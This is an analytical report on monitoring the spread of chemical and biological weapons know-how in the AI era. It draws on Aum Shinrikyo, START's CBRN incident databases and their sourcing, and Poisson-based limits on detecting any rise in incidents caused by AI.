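# Tracking the spread of chemical and biological weapons know-how through AI tools

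## What does it mean to track the spread of dangerous know-how?

Chemical weapons injure with toxic substances, and biological weapons with disease-causing organisms or toxins produced by living things. Most databases and laws group both with radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. For much of the twentieth century, states made these weapons, and analysts monitored states. Analysts have since begun to monitor violent non-state actors too, meaning people or groups that use or plan violence but are not part of a state. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, they have also considered the possibility that such people will learn what they need from an AI model.

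Tracking the spread of know-how means recording over time who is acquiring it and how far they get with it. Nobody can observe know-how directly, so the record consists of indirect evidence, such as a purchase, a conversation, an arrest, a patient in hospital or a model's score on a test.

### Written information and practised skill

Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate uses but can also help someone make or use a weapon. Batalis (2024) points out in *Anticipating Biological Risk* that the underlying science is the same whatever the reader intends, so a record that someone read about a pathogen seldom shows why they read it. *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, dismisses "dual use" as an anachronism because the term assumes two kinds of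 user, civilian and military, while biology now also has company scientists, hobbyists and well-equipped amateurs.

Some know-how is tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained by practice that written instructions convey poorly or not at all. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, traces the idea to the economist Friedrich von Hayek and to Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends partly on learned practices and unstated standards. AI developers have tried to write questions that test for this knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tacit-knowledge questions, which should be obscure to anyone outside the field, and troubleshooting questions, whose answers only people who have tried the procedure would know. However, a multiple-choice question can test only the part of a skill that someone has put into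 words.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, also ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group yet discovered. That programme shows how far information and money can fall short of a working weapon. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig and based on interviews and letters with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, describes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* a group with millions of dollars, its own buildings, access to published science and a programme head who had done doctoral work in virology. Members released material several times in the early 1990s but, as far as anyone can tell, made nobody ill.

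The programme head lacked practical experience with bacteria, and Bleek takes the case as evidence of how much tacit knowledge matters. The evidence is imperfect, because Bleek also calls the causes of failure somewhat ambiguous and thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism and would have faced several further obstacles if it had. The lesson also doesn't fully apply to chemistry. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. A single measure of "CBRN know-how" would hide this difference between biological and chemical weapons.

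Members of a group also have to pass skills to one another. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including the American, Soviet and South African ones, and found that gathering information and expertise did not guarantee success. Management, the organisation of work and the social setting could advance or stall a programme. Secrecy also hindered programmes, because people who must hide their work cannot freely teach one another.

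Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, think that analysts take too much comfort from all this. They argue that the supposedly tacit part of a technical project breaks down into separate capabilities, many of which a language model can describe. Their main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but taught himself demanding chemical work from online sources and built a bomb. This is strong evidence against the view that only an apprenticeship can teach such work. It is weaker evidence about biology, because it comes from chemistry, where Danzig thought recipes helped people more. Brent and McKelvey maintain, however, that Breivik's work was more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses. They also tested AI models in dialogue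 and judged the guidance accurate, but this doesn't show that a novice could use it successfully in a laboratory.

The dispute affects what monitors can infer from records of what people read and ask. If the hard part of the work can't be put into words, those records will overstate how many people could use what they learned. But if Brent and McKelvey are right, people now learn some of the work in conversation with AI tools, and records of those conversations are better evidence of what they can do.

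### How violent groups take up a technology

Diffusion is the spread of a technique or knowledge to people who did not have it. The Combating Terrorism Center article uses this term instead of "proliferation", which suited a time when a few state laboratories held a known set of weapons. Open, commercial innovation is harder to monitor, and analysts may not know which new biological agents to look for.

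Research on diffusion began with ordinary innovations, and it usually finds that a few people adopt early and most wait. An article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, applies this to terrorism, drawing on Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2019). In Cronin's account, most violent groups adopt a technology only after it has become cheap and available, someone has shown that it works, and it is easy to use. Her historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, and a review on the defence website War on the Rocks concludes from them that diffusion was as critical as invention. Armed drones spread in a similar way. The Houthis and Islamic State were early users, and by 2023 a researcher had counted 18 militant actors linked to more than five drone attacks each over the preceding decade.

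Some extremists adopt a technology before it becomes popular. Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader, set up a computer bulletin board for white supremacists in 1984, when fewer than one in ten Americans owned a computer. He had to overcome scepticism within his movement to do it. A method that looks only for popular techniques would have missed him.

Early adopters usually do badly at first. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes four phases: flawed experiments, iteration, a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and then a contest with the authorities' countermeasures. Know-how can also shrink. Islamic State got steadily better at building vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died.

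Much of what slows adoption has little to do with information. Ideology can deter some groups. Broekaert and Clarke cite research that found racially motivated extremists suspicious of technology companies, while Salafi-jihadists tend to regard technology as morally neutral. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka (2025) interviewed for *Revolution or Evolution?* commonly objected that risk analysts expect too much novelty from violent actors, most of whom stick to familiar weapons. Harmful biological information became easier to find over three decades, but few non-state actors moved from interest to tangible action in that time.

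Biological weapons largely fall short of Cronin's thresholds. Aum's releases gave imitators no proof that the method worked, and the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a ruse to lure groups like his into wasted effort. An AI model could lower the threshold for ease of use without changing the one for proven effectiveness. The four-phase pattern also suggests that counting attacks may reveal the danger too late, since failed experiments may attract little notice until the breakthrough has already happened.

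### Stages and the traces they leave

Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons programme into research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. Batalis mainly separates planning from physical execution, and cautions that real projects return to earlier steps and repeat them. Five stages are enough for following traces.

| Stage | Traces it may leave | Who may hold them |
|---|---|---|
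| Interest | Posts, manifestos, remarks to friends | Acquaintances, online platforms, police |
| Information | Chat logs, search records, notes | AI providers, search companies, police after a seizure |
| Materials | Orders, customer checks, refused sales | Sellers, DNA synthesis companies, licensing authorities |
| Production | Accidents, injuries, smells, complaints | Neighbours, hospitals, police |
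| Use | Casualties, environmental samples, claims of responsibility | Hospitals, public health laboratories, police, press |

A provider, in the second row, is a company that runs an AI model as a service and can therefore keep records of its use. Making something and using it are in separate rows because one does not imply the other. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) treats a capability as a concern only where someone could both create an agent and use it in an attack.

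Traces from the early stages are common and mostly innocent, because students, novelists and worried parents leave them too. Later traces are rarer and easier to interpret, but they leave less time to act. Montague (2023) favours looking for the large footprint of a serious development programme over worrying about every individual with some access to biotechnology. That approach is better suited to finding an organisation with premises and staff than a person who has only asked questions. The table also shows that the evidence is scattered. An AI provider may see a question and a seller may see an order, but neither would ordinarily know that they have the same customer.

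Evidence can be collected and never examined. When neighbours of an Aum building complained about a foul smell, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. Even then, investigators cared more about the chemical programme because only that one had caused casualties. Key members had apparently never given a detailed account of the biological work until Danzig's team interviewed them. The risk of leaving traces also changes behaviour. The cult avoided some legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared investigators could trace a purchase back to it.

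### Four quantities that rise and fall separately

Monitoring of AI and weapons may measure any of four things, which public debate often confuses. Model capability is how well an AI system performs on a test, such as the share of laboratory questions it answers correctly. Attempts are users' requests for help with a weapon, whether or not the model gives any. Uplift is how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a task, compared with using only the other sources available to that person. Incidents are recorded events in which harm occurred or someone attempted it.

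Writers use "uplift" loosely. Bajema and Zarka use it only for novices and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI makes skilled people even more capable. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, define capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. Their definition doesn't compare AI with a search engine or a textbook, and without such a comparison it is hard to distinguish uplift from capability.

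The four measures can diverge, as an invented example shows. A company runs a chatbot with a million users. In the first year, the model answers 40 of 100 test questions, and 200 users ask it for help with a weapon. Researchers give a harmless laboratory task to two groups of 100 people, one with the chatbot and one with only a search engine. Twenty people in each group finish it, so uplift is zero. The police record two incidents.

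In the second year a new model answers 80 of the 100 questions, twice as many as before. When the trial is repeated, 20 people in each group still finish, because the rest fail at a step that depends on steady hands. Uplift, requests and incidents all stay the same. In the third year a television drama about a poisoner raises the number of users who ask about weapons from 200 to 600, nearly all of them curious viewers, and nothing else changes. In the fourth year the company lets users show the chatbot their workbench through a camera. The written test score stays at 80, but 35 people in the chatbot group now finish the task, compared with 20 in the other group, an uplift of 15 percentage points. Requests stay at 600 and incidents at two, because nobody who gained from the change wanted to hurt anyone. In the fifth year incidents rise to five because a group copies a crime from the news without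 using an AI model.

Real evidence shows at least one such gap. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but so far mainly affects digital tasks, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports large gains for novices on such tasks. Neither finding translates directly into success in a laboratory. None of the four quantities measures intent, which Bajema and Zarka regard as decisive. Attempts come closest, but they can be a poor substitute, as the third year of the example shows.

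### Incidents, near misses and leading indicators

Each database and each law defines an incident differently. Some events are also missing from every count because nobody noticed them. Aum's first biological releases in 1990 were attempts at mass harm, but the authorities did not know about them at the time, so a count made that year would have left them out.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an abandoned or interrupted plot. Near misses are harder still to record. In the autumn of 1990 Japanese police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. The police did not know they had interrupted two weapons programmes, so they had no reason to record it. The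 cult resumed its biological work in 1992. Bleek concludes that failed attacks may be early signs of more successful ones, which is a reason to collect records of near misses.

Used that way, near misses can serve as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before incidents do and may give warning of them. Other possible indicators measure technology instead of plots. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) asked experts to rate the current and near-term maturity of eight biotechnologies, then used the ratings to estimate how far each might lower the barriers for non-state actors. Analysts can repeat the exercise to track changes over time. This approach is appealing because historical incident data may not account for radical developments in biotechnology, as the Combating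 Terrorism Center has warned.

It is difficult to establish whether such an indicator gives any warning. The usual check is to compare its past movements with the incidents that followed, but Bleek knew of only two non-state efforts to make and spread an aerosolised biological weapon or anthrax bacteria, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. With so few cases, if an indicator rose for years and no incident followed in the next decade, researchers could not tell whether the warning was false or early.

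## What do databases of chemical and biological incidents show?

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps what it calls the largest public databases of ideologically motivated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events and the people behind them. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*, most earlier work on CBRN terrorism theorized from a few famous cases. Older datasets were narrow or recorded few details, and most treated every source as equally reliable. START's own Global Terrorism Database was the only one being revised.

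START now has three CBRN databases. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, a START report from January 2025, gives their size.

| Database | What one entry is | Period | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | An attack, attempt or plot with an ideological motive | 1990–2024 | 593 |
| Actors | An identified person who used or sought a CBRN weapon, for ideological or criminal reasons | 1932–2024 | 541 |
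| Criminal events | An attack or plot with a purely criminal motive | Mainly 2014–2023 | 71 |

### How an event enters the record

The event database is the online successor to Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN). *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced POICN with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists three conditions that an event must meet. The act must be intentional. It must involve actual, planned or threatened violence, and damage to property is enough. The person or group responsible must also operate independently of any state. A state may supply materials or training, but it may not direct the operation.

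Under these conditions, POICN covered attacks, failed attempts, plots and what START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* page calls "proto-plots". Coders enter the agent that the plotters wanted, even if they ended up with a different one, so the agent field is a better guide to plotters' ambitions than to their abilities.

START's researchers use only public material, such as news articles, court documents and government reports, and don't interview investigators or use restricted government files. Public sources can be wrong, and a government may hide or exaggerate terrorism for its own ends. In *Speaking Truth to Sources*, Ackerman and Pinson (2016) found no other dataset on conflict or terrorism that published a full rating of its sources, so they designed a rating system for POICN.

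Under this system, coders rate each source for objectivity and for competence, meaning how well its author and publisher can report on the subject. They then count the independent sources that report the event, excluding any that score low on either rating. Several articles from one publisher count as one source, as do sources that share a bias.

Suppose five articles report that a militia poisoned a well. Two are from the same newspaper, one is from a foreign news agency, and two are from a rival militia's website, which coders rate low for objectivity. The event then has two independent sources, the newspaper and the news agency.

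Coders also flag events whose nature is unclear even when the facts are undisputed. In one case, dozens of people had died of a disease, but it was unclear from the evidence whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate. This problem arises particularly with biological weapons, because a deliberate outbreak can look like a natural one. For 84 of POICN's 139 core variables, such as the number of victims, coders could also mark whether sources disagreed or whether only one source gave the detail.

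Filtering incidents by their ratings changes the results. Ackerman and Pinson rated 449 incidents from 1990 to 2010 and found that the apprehension rate changed by 13 percentage points when they kept only the well-sourced cases. In Russia and Eastern Europe, the number of events in which someone possessed a weapon more than doubled when they included the less well-sourced cases. However, a strict filter is likely to remove real events from places with few independent newspapers. Publishing the ratings lets each analyst choose which cases to include.

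START also corrects the record as old cases come to light. In recent updates, its researchers searched for new events and for ones they had missed as far back as January 2000. Tin and colleagues found 565 events for 1990–2020, 48 more than POICN had for 1990–2017. Binder reports that no year after 2017 has had more than 10 events, so 2018 to 2020 can account for at most 30 of the 48. The remaining 18 or more are presumably older events that START added later. (START's project page gives 2016 as POICN's final year, in which case events from 2017 explain some of the difference.) Because START adds some events late, its data are likely to be least complete for the most recent years, when people have had access to capable AI models.

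### Ideological events, people and crimes

The event and actor databases differ on who seeks these weapons. Ethnonationalist groups account for 126 events but only 18 named people, while the extreme right accounts for 22 events and 56 people. START can enter a person only if a public source identifies them, and an insurgent who releases a chemical in a war zone is much less likely to be named than a defendant in an American court. The actor database therefore mostly records people whom the authorities caught and named, and may not describe the typical attacker.

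START added the criminal database as an experiment. While compiling the list of actors, its researchers kept finding purely criminal cases with many victims, which every existing CBRN database left out. Motive can be a weak reason to exclude a case. Of five toxin attacks on the US president since 2012, START judged four unambiguously criminal and left them out of the event database. That database does include 43 suspected criminal events, because the choice of target or the circumstances suggested a possible ideological motive.

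The 71 events in the criminal database caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. That is more than half as many injuries as START attributes to CBRN agents in all 593 ideological events. These figures are not good evidence that criminals are more dangerous per event, because the criminal database is a small prototype and START deliberately added some noteworthy older cases. But a database that covers only ideological violence would miss substantial harm. Some of this harm was unintended. Binder describes offenders who wanted to hurt an employer or a business rival and either didn't know about the danger to everyone else or didn't care.

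Binder finds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders, people who already had access through their jobs. An analyst who tracked only terrorist groups would miss the most skilled biological cases in the collection.

### What the counts show

Of the 593 ideological events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309 ended earlier, for instance because the police intervened or the plotters gave up. Chemical agents were involved in 76.9% of all events and biological agents in 22.3%, including 51 events in which plotters explored both. Among the attacks and attempts, chemical agents were involved in 83.5%, and only 28 (9.9%) used a biological agent.

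Every biological attack or attempt in the database since 2011 has used a toxin. Unlike disease-causing organisms, toxins can't multiply or spread from one person to another. The database therefore records no attempt by an ideological group to release a living pathogen in more than a decade. Such attempts may still have happened, because one that made nobody ill could easily go unnoticed, as Aum Shinrikyo's early releases did.

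START knows of 546 people killed by CBRN agents in these events and at least 5,845 who were injured. Binder expects the true numbers are higher. He reports that 65 of the 284 attacks and attempts caused deaths and gives this as 31.3%, but 65 of 284 is 22.9%. For 28 of the attacks, the number of deaths can't be established from public information. If all 28 were fatal and none was already among the 65, the share would be at most 32.7%.

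Tin and colleagues counted 980 deaths by 2020 in an earlier version of the same database. Their toll is much higher than Binder's, probably because they included all fatalities, whereas Binder counted only deaths from the agents themselves. If a bomb contains a toxic chemical and the blast kills ten people, only the first total would include those deaths. Tin and colleagues also report 2.22 deaths "per attack" for chemical agents. They divided 965 deaths by 434 chemical events, which include plots that never became attacks, so the figure understates the average number of deaths per chemical attack.

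The number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally fallen since about 2000, with exceptions in 2005 and from 2014 to 2017. A few campaigns account for most of the peaks. Aum Shinrikyo was responsible for the surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for another in 2007, and Islamic State for the last, from 2014 to 2017. Nine of the 12 attacks in 2010 were in Afghanistan. Since 2021, every recorded attack has been in Ukraine or Russia.

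At least 122 of the 284 recorded attacks (43%) happened in the immediate context of an active insurgency. Binder argues that researchers have confused insurgents with terrorists for decades, although insurgents often have more resources and a more stable place to work. He also finds that insurgents' chemical attacks have become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. The fall in the number of events is therefore not evidence that know-how is declining, because a few capable groups could be improving while the total falls. Insurgents' interest in biological weapons has been slight and mostly exploratory.

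Plots that stopped short of an attack followed a different pattern, rising fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005, falling sharply, and then reviving from 2008 to 2012 and again from 2015 to 2020. Binder thinks these changes reflect stronger enforcement. If he is right, recorded plots may rise because the police are looking harder, even when the number of people plotting hasn't changed.

### Low skill and failed plots

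Binder concludes that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience. He says the same of most ideologically motivated people who carried out an attack. This fits the crude methods used in most recorded incidents, but the biographical evidence is thin. START does not know the education of 393 of the 541 people in the actor database. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some university education, and where START could identify a field, it was most often medical.

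Those 148 people are probably not typical. Reporters have more reason to mention that a suspect studied microbiology than that he left school at 16, so the known cases may make the whole group look better educated than it is. Officials often release few personal details, and privacy rules often block access to the most useful court documents, such as the reports that judges receive before sentencing. The missing data are compatible with either view of the typical actor's education. Binder's assessment of skill is based more on what people did than on their qualifications.

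The deadliest individual cases support him. Twelve people in the actor database carried out plots that killed at least five people each, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives. START knows of an advanced education in only one case and judged from public reporting that the others probably had none. So a person can kill several others with a toxic substance without expert knowledge, and an AI model may have little to add in such cases. The record contains almost no attacks that demand expertise, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if expertise became easier to obtain. In their encyclopaedia article *CBRN Terrorism*, Binder and Ackerman (2023) expect low-end events to remain the most common, but they warn that technologies which make acquisition easier could raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack.

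Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. A failed plot can show what people wanted, which targets they chose and where they got stuck, while a successful attack shows that one method worked for one group. This is useful for tracking know-how, since new information might remove the obstacle that stopped a past plot. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* used the POICN database to study cases in which someone stopped the plotters, which earlier scholars had neglected.

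Plotters can also remain dangerous after a chemical or biological plot fails. START knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to place a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, its controller in Syria directed it back to a chemical plan, which the authorities then stopped. A count of chemical incidents alone would show one interrupted plot and miss the attempt to destroy an aircraft.

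The 32 cases are probably a small and unusual selection. Most people who consider a chemical weapon and give up have no reason to tell anyone, and investigators may find out only after arresting them for something else. Binder raises the possibility that many people who carried out successful conventional attacks first looked into CBRN weapons. If so, the database understates how many people have been interested in these weapons and overstates the share who persisted.

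### What the databases miss

Because START uses only public sources, it can't include plots that an intelligence service has stopped and kept secret. The number of such plots is unknown and may change over time as governments become more or less willing to disclose them.

Reporting also differs greatly between countries. The United States accounts for 125 of the 593 ideological events, 187 of the 541 actors and 44 of the 71 criminal events. Binder thinks the number of actors is more likely due to the openness of American courts than to the country having more such people. By contrast, Chinese authorities reported only 24 events for the whole period, and 22 of them came from 1998 and involved a single group. That one disclosure makes 1998 look like an exceptional year worldwide, and it suggests that China's near-zero count in other years reflects what the government chose to publish.

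The share of events that reached an attack or attempt varies by ideology. All 22 anti-abortion events did, compared with two of the 22 right-wing events. Binder labels this share "success", although it includes failed attempts. Anti-abortion extremists probably also had unfinished plots that never came to public notice, so differences in this measure may reflect detection more than competence.

VERTIC's *CBRN Cases Database* covers court cases and administrative proceedings over CBRN materials, equipment and technology. VERTIC, an independent charity that helps put arms control agreements into practice, runs the database with funding from Norway. For each case, its researchers summarise the facts, the national and international rules that applied, and the outcome. They rely on public sources and on information that others volunteer, which they check. The database has no official status.

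VERTIC's approach can capture events that START would exclude, such as an illegal shipment by a company with no violent purpose. It may also be more directly relevant to know-how, because "technology" in export law usually includes technical information as well as equipment. But the database only includes cases that led to legal proceedings, so it leaves out unidentified attackers and most chemical attacks in wars where nobody is ever tried. Countries that prosecute often and publish their judgments will also look worse than countries that do neither. VERTIC designed the database to show how states enforce their rules, and a rise in cases could mean better enforcement as easily as more wrongdoing.

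START's data are also ageing. Its researchers collected events up to June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The total was still 593 when START published Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*, in April 2025. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* page in January 2026 and its *Criminal CBRN Event Database (Beta) Search* page in June 2026 both listed 31 December 2024 as the date of the last update. The US Defense Department funded the work in Binder (2025), and START does not say on these pages whether the funding continues. The event database took about five years to build, so another group could not quickly replace it if START stopped.

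In these publications, START's researchers describe no variable that records whether a perpetrator used an AI system. START could add one, since its coders work from documents and can return to old cases. But the new field would probably have many blanks, because coders would depend on a journalist or a court mentioning the AI system. Even education is missing for nearly three-quarters of the people they list. Without such a field, analysts can only turn to separate databases of AI incidents or look for a change in the total number of events after AI models became widely available, which would be hard to detect statistically with so few events a year.

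## Could incident counts reveal an effect of AI?

If AI models helped more people carry out chemical or biological attacks, the number of recorded incidents should eventually rise. But the number also varies by chance, so an analyst has to know how high it can get in a year through chance alone before treating a high count as evidence of a change.

### How much a small count varies by chance

The usual tool is the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the average is μ, the probability of exactly y events is:

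P(y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y ÷ y!

Here e is about 2.718, and y! means all the whole numbers from 1 to y multiplied together. With an average of five events a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−5), or 0.7%. The chance of y events is the chance of y − 1 events multiplied by μ ÷ y, which gives 3.4% for one event and 8.4% for two. Four and five are the most likely counts, but each has a chance of only about 18%.

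The formula fits some real data very closely. *The Poisson Distribution* (2003), a set of course notes, reproduces a classic example from the records of ten army corps over 20 years. Horse kicks killed 122 men in those 200 "corps-years", an average of 0.61 per corps-year. The formula predicts about 109 corps-years without a death, and there were 109.

Now suppose that chemical and biological incidents have averaged five a year. This baseline is illustrative, but it is of the same order as START's recent totals. By convention, a count is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that high less than 5% of the time. Nine or more incidents would occur by chance in 6.8% of years and ten or more in 3.2%, so a single year would need at least ten incidents to be significant.

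Suppose AI then doubles the true rate to ten a year. The count would reach ten in about 54% of years, so an analyst who looked at one year would miss the doubling almost half the time. With three years of data, the expected total without any change is 15, the bar is 23, and the chance of noticing a doubling rises to about 92%. If the rate rose by half instead, the chance would be 22% after one year and a little under half after three. The drawback of waiting is that by the third year people may be using much more capable models than in the first.

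These figures are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows the baseline exactly. In practice, the analyst has to estimate it from a few past years. If there were 25 events in five years, the table in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives a 95% range of 16.2 to 36.9 for the expected five-year total, or 3.2 to 7.4 events a year. If the true baseline were 7.4, about one year in five would reach ten events without any change in the rate. Repeating the one-year test every year for a decade would also give a 28% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the rate never changed.

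The assumption that events are independent is a bigger problem. *The Poisson Distribution* warns against using the formula for "lumpy" events such as deaths in plane crashes, since one crash can kill many people. The number of crashes comes closer to the Poisson pattern. For the same reason, a count of attacks is easier to interpret than a count of victims. But attacks are lumpy too when one group carries out a campaign, as Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State did. Attacks can also inspire imitators. *Testing a rational choice model*, a study of aircraft hijackings, found that a cluster of hijackings led to more hijackings only when the attempts in the cluster had succeeded.

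Lumpiness makes the yearly count vary more than the formula predicts, which statisticians call over-dispersion. If the variance, a measure of spread, were twice the average instead of equal to it, ten or more events would occur by chance in 9% of years under the negative binomial distribution, a common model for such data. The threshold for a single year would rise to 12 events, and the chance of noticing a doubling would fall from 54% to 33%.

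Research on wars shows how long it can take to detect a change in the rate of very rare events. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the "long peace" after the Second World War was a real change. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, so the rate roughly halved. Yet when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, most contained a stretch at least as peaceful. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be distinguishable from chance. Chemical and biological incidents are more frequent than large wars, but the mass-casualty attacks that people fear most are no more frequent than those wars.

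### What zero events allow an analyst to conclude

For some kinds of attack the count is zero, which puts only a loose limit on the true average. If the true average for a period is μ, the chance of seeing no events is e^(−μ), which is 5% when μ is about 3. Seeing no events therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, an average above about 3 for that period, but nothing lower. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons. If n is more than 30 and none of n patients has had a complication, the risk per patient could still be as high as 3 ÷ n.

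The bound grows when some events go unnoticed. If investigators detect only half of all events, an average of 6 events would produce an average of 3 detections, so with zero detections the bound is about 6. If they detect one in ten, the bound is 30.

START's data contain no attempted attack with a living pathogen by an ideological group from 2012 to mid-2024. Over those 12 and a half years, the bound of 3 events works out to about one every four years, or one every two years if half of such attempts go undetected. This calculation assumes a constant rate, which someone worried about AI would dispute. For the first year after the release of a more capable model, a count of zero would only exclude a rate above three a year, far higher than anyone has observed. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that a new model is harmless, and no evidence that it is dangerous.

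### Other reasons for the count to change

Even a rise too large to be chance could have many causes, most obviously war. Every attack START has recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began nine months before ChatGPT's release. A simple comparison of the years before and after the release would therefore largely show the difference between peace and war.

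Police effort also affects the count, as it may have in START's record of interrupted plots. AI could also make plots easier to discover, because a plotter who consults a chatbot may leave a written record. The number of recorded plots would then rise even if the chatbot had helped nobody.

START works from public sources, so press attention affects which incidents it counts. When editors are interested in AI and weapons, a minor poisoning case that would previously have received a paragraph in a local paper may get national coverage and enter the database.

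Some incidents are discovered late, so gaps in START's newest years could hide a real rise at first. A fairer method would compare the number of events known at a fixed time after each year ended, such as 18 months. Analysts would need old copies of the database, and START's numbered releases would help anyone who had kept them.

### Why the standard remedies struggle

Epidemiologists often face the same problem when they evaluate a law that applies to a whole population. One of their main methods is interrupted time series analysis. The analyst measures the trend before the law, extends it forward to estimate what would have happened without the law, and compares that estimate with what did happen. The model allows for a sudden jump at the start date, a change in slope afterwards, or both.

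*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data covered 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with 600 to 1,100 admissions a month. The analysis showed an 11% fall after the ban. Even the month with the fewest admissions had about as many as START has events in 35 years.

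AI also lacks the clear start date that the method needs. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is one candidate, but early users had a much weaker model than later ones, and people took up the technology gradually. The delay between a first question to a chatbot and an arrest could be weeks or years. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected form of the effect in advance, because an analyst who chooses it after seeing the data is more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect. New models come out every few months, so almost any rise in incidents will closely follow a release.

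The method has worked for terrorism when the dates were clear. Enders, Cauley and Sandler (1990), in *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies*, applied it to four measures taken between January 1973 and April 1986, including metal detectors in airports and the American strike on Libya. Researchers studying hijackings also had plenty of data. According to START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, they collected data on 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003 and found fewer new attempts once metal detectors and checkpoints made arrest more certain.

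A comparison group can control for some of the confounders. *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2018) recommends adding a second series that other events of the period would affect but the intervention would not. If both series change together, the cause is probably something other than the intervention. One of the paper's examples compares Canadian provinces that introduced a cycle helmet law with provinces that had none.

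There is no obvious equivalent for AI. Countries where few people use chatbots probably differ from others in how openly they report incidents, and information obtained with AI in one country can reach people in another, a problem Lopez Bernal and colleagues call contamination. Comparing plotters who used AI with those who did not would require knowing who used it, and those who chose to use it may differ from the rest in age or skill.

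Stabbings and vehicle attacks could serve as the comparison, because they need little know-how but depend on much the same political tensions and police forces. Bombings would be a poor choice, since a chatbot that helps with chemistry might help with those too. However, plotters switch between methods, as the Islamic State cell in Sydney did. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found strong evidence in quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 that some types of attack replace each other while others rise together. If AI led some attackers to switch from knives to poison, stabbings would fall and the comparison would exaggerate AI's effect on total violence.

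### A more frequent series with a recent peak

Analysts could avoid some of the statistical problems by studying a more common crime. Benda and Doctor (2025), in *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States*, collected 110 cases from 2009 to 2024 in which US federal prosecutors charged someone over a terrorist plot or attack with explosives. They included a case only if court documents named the person or group responsible, stated a terrorist motive and identified a target inside the United States. The dataset leaves out cases with sealed records and investigations that ended without a charge.

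The highest count, 16, came in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, up from two in 2022 and about five in 2023. Chance is not a good explanation for the peak. The other 15 years averaged 6.3 cases, and at that rate the Poisson probability of 16 or more cases in a year is below one in 1,000. This result shows that a model with a constant rate and independent events fits the series poorly, but it doesn't identify what changed, so it can't establish an effect of AI.

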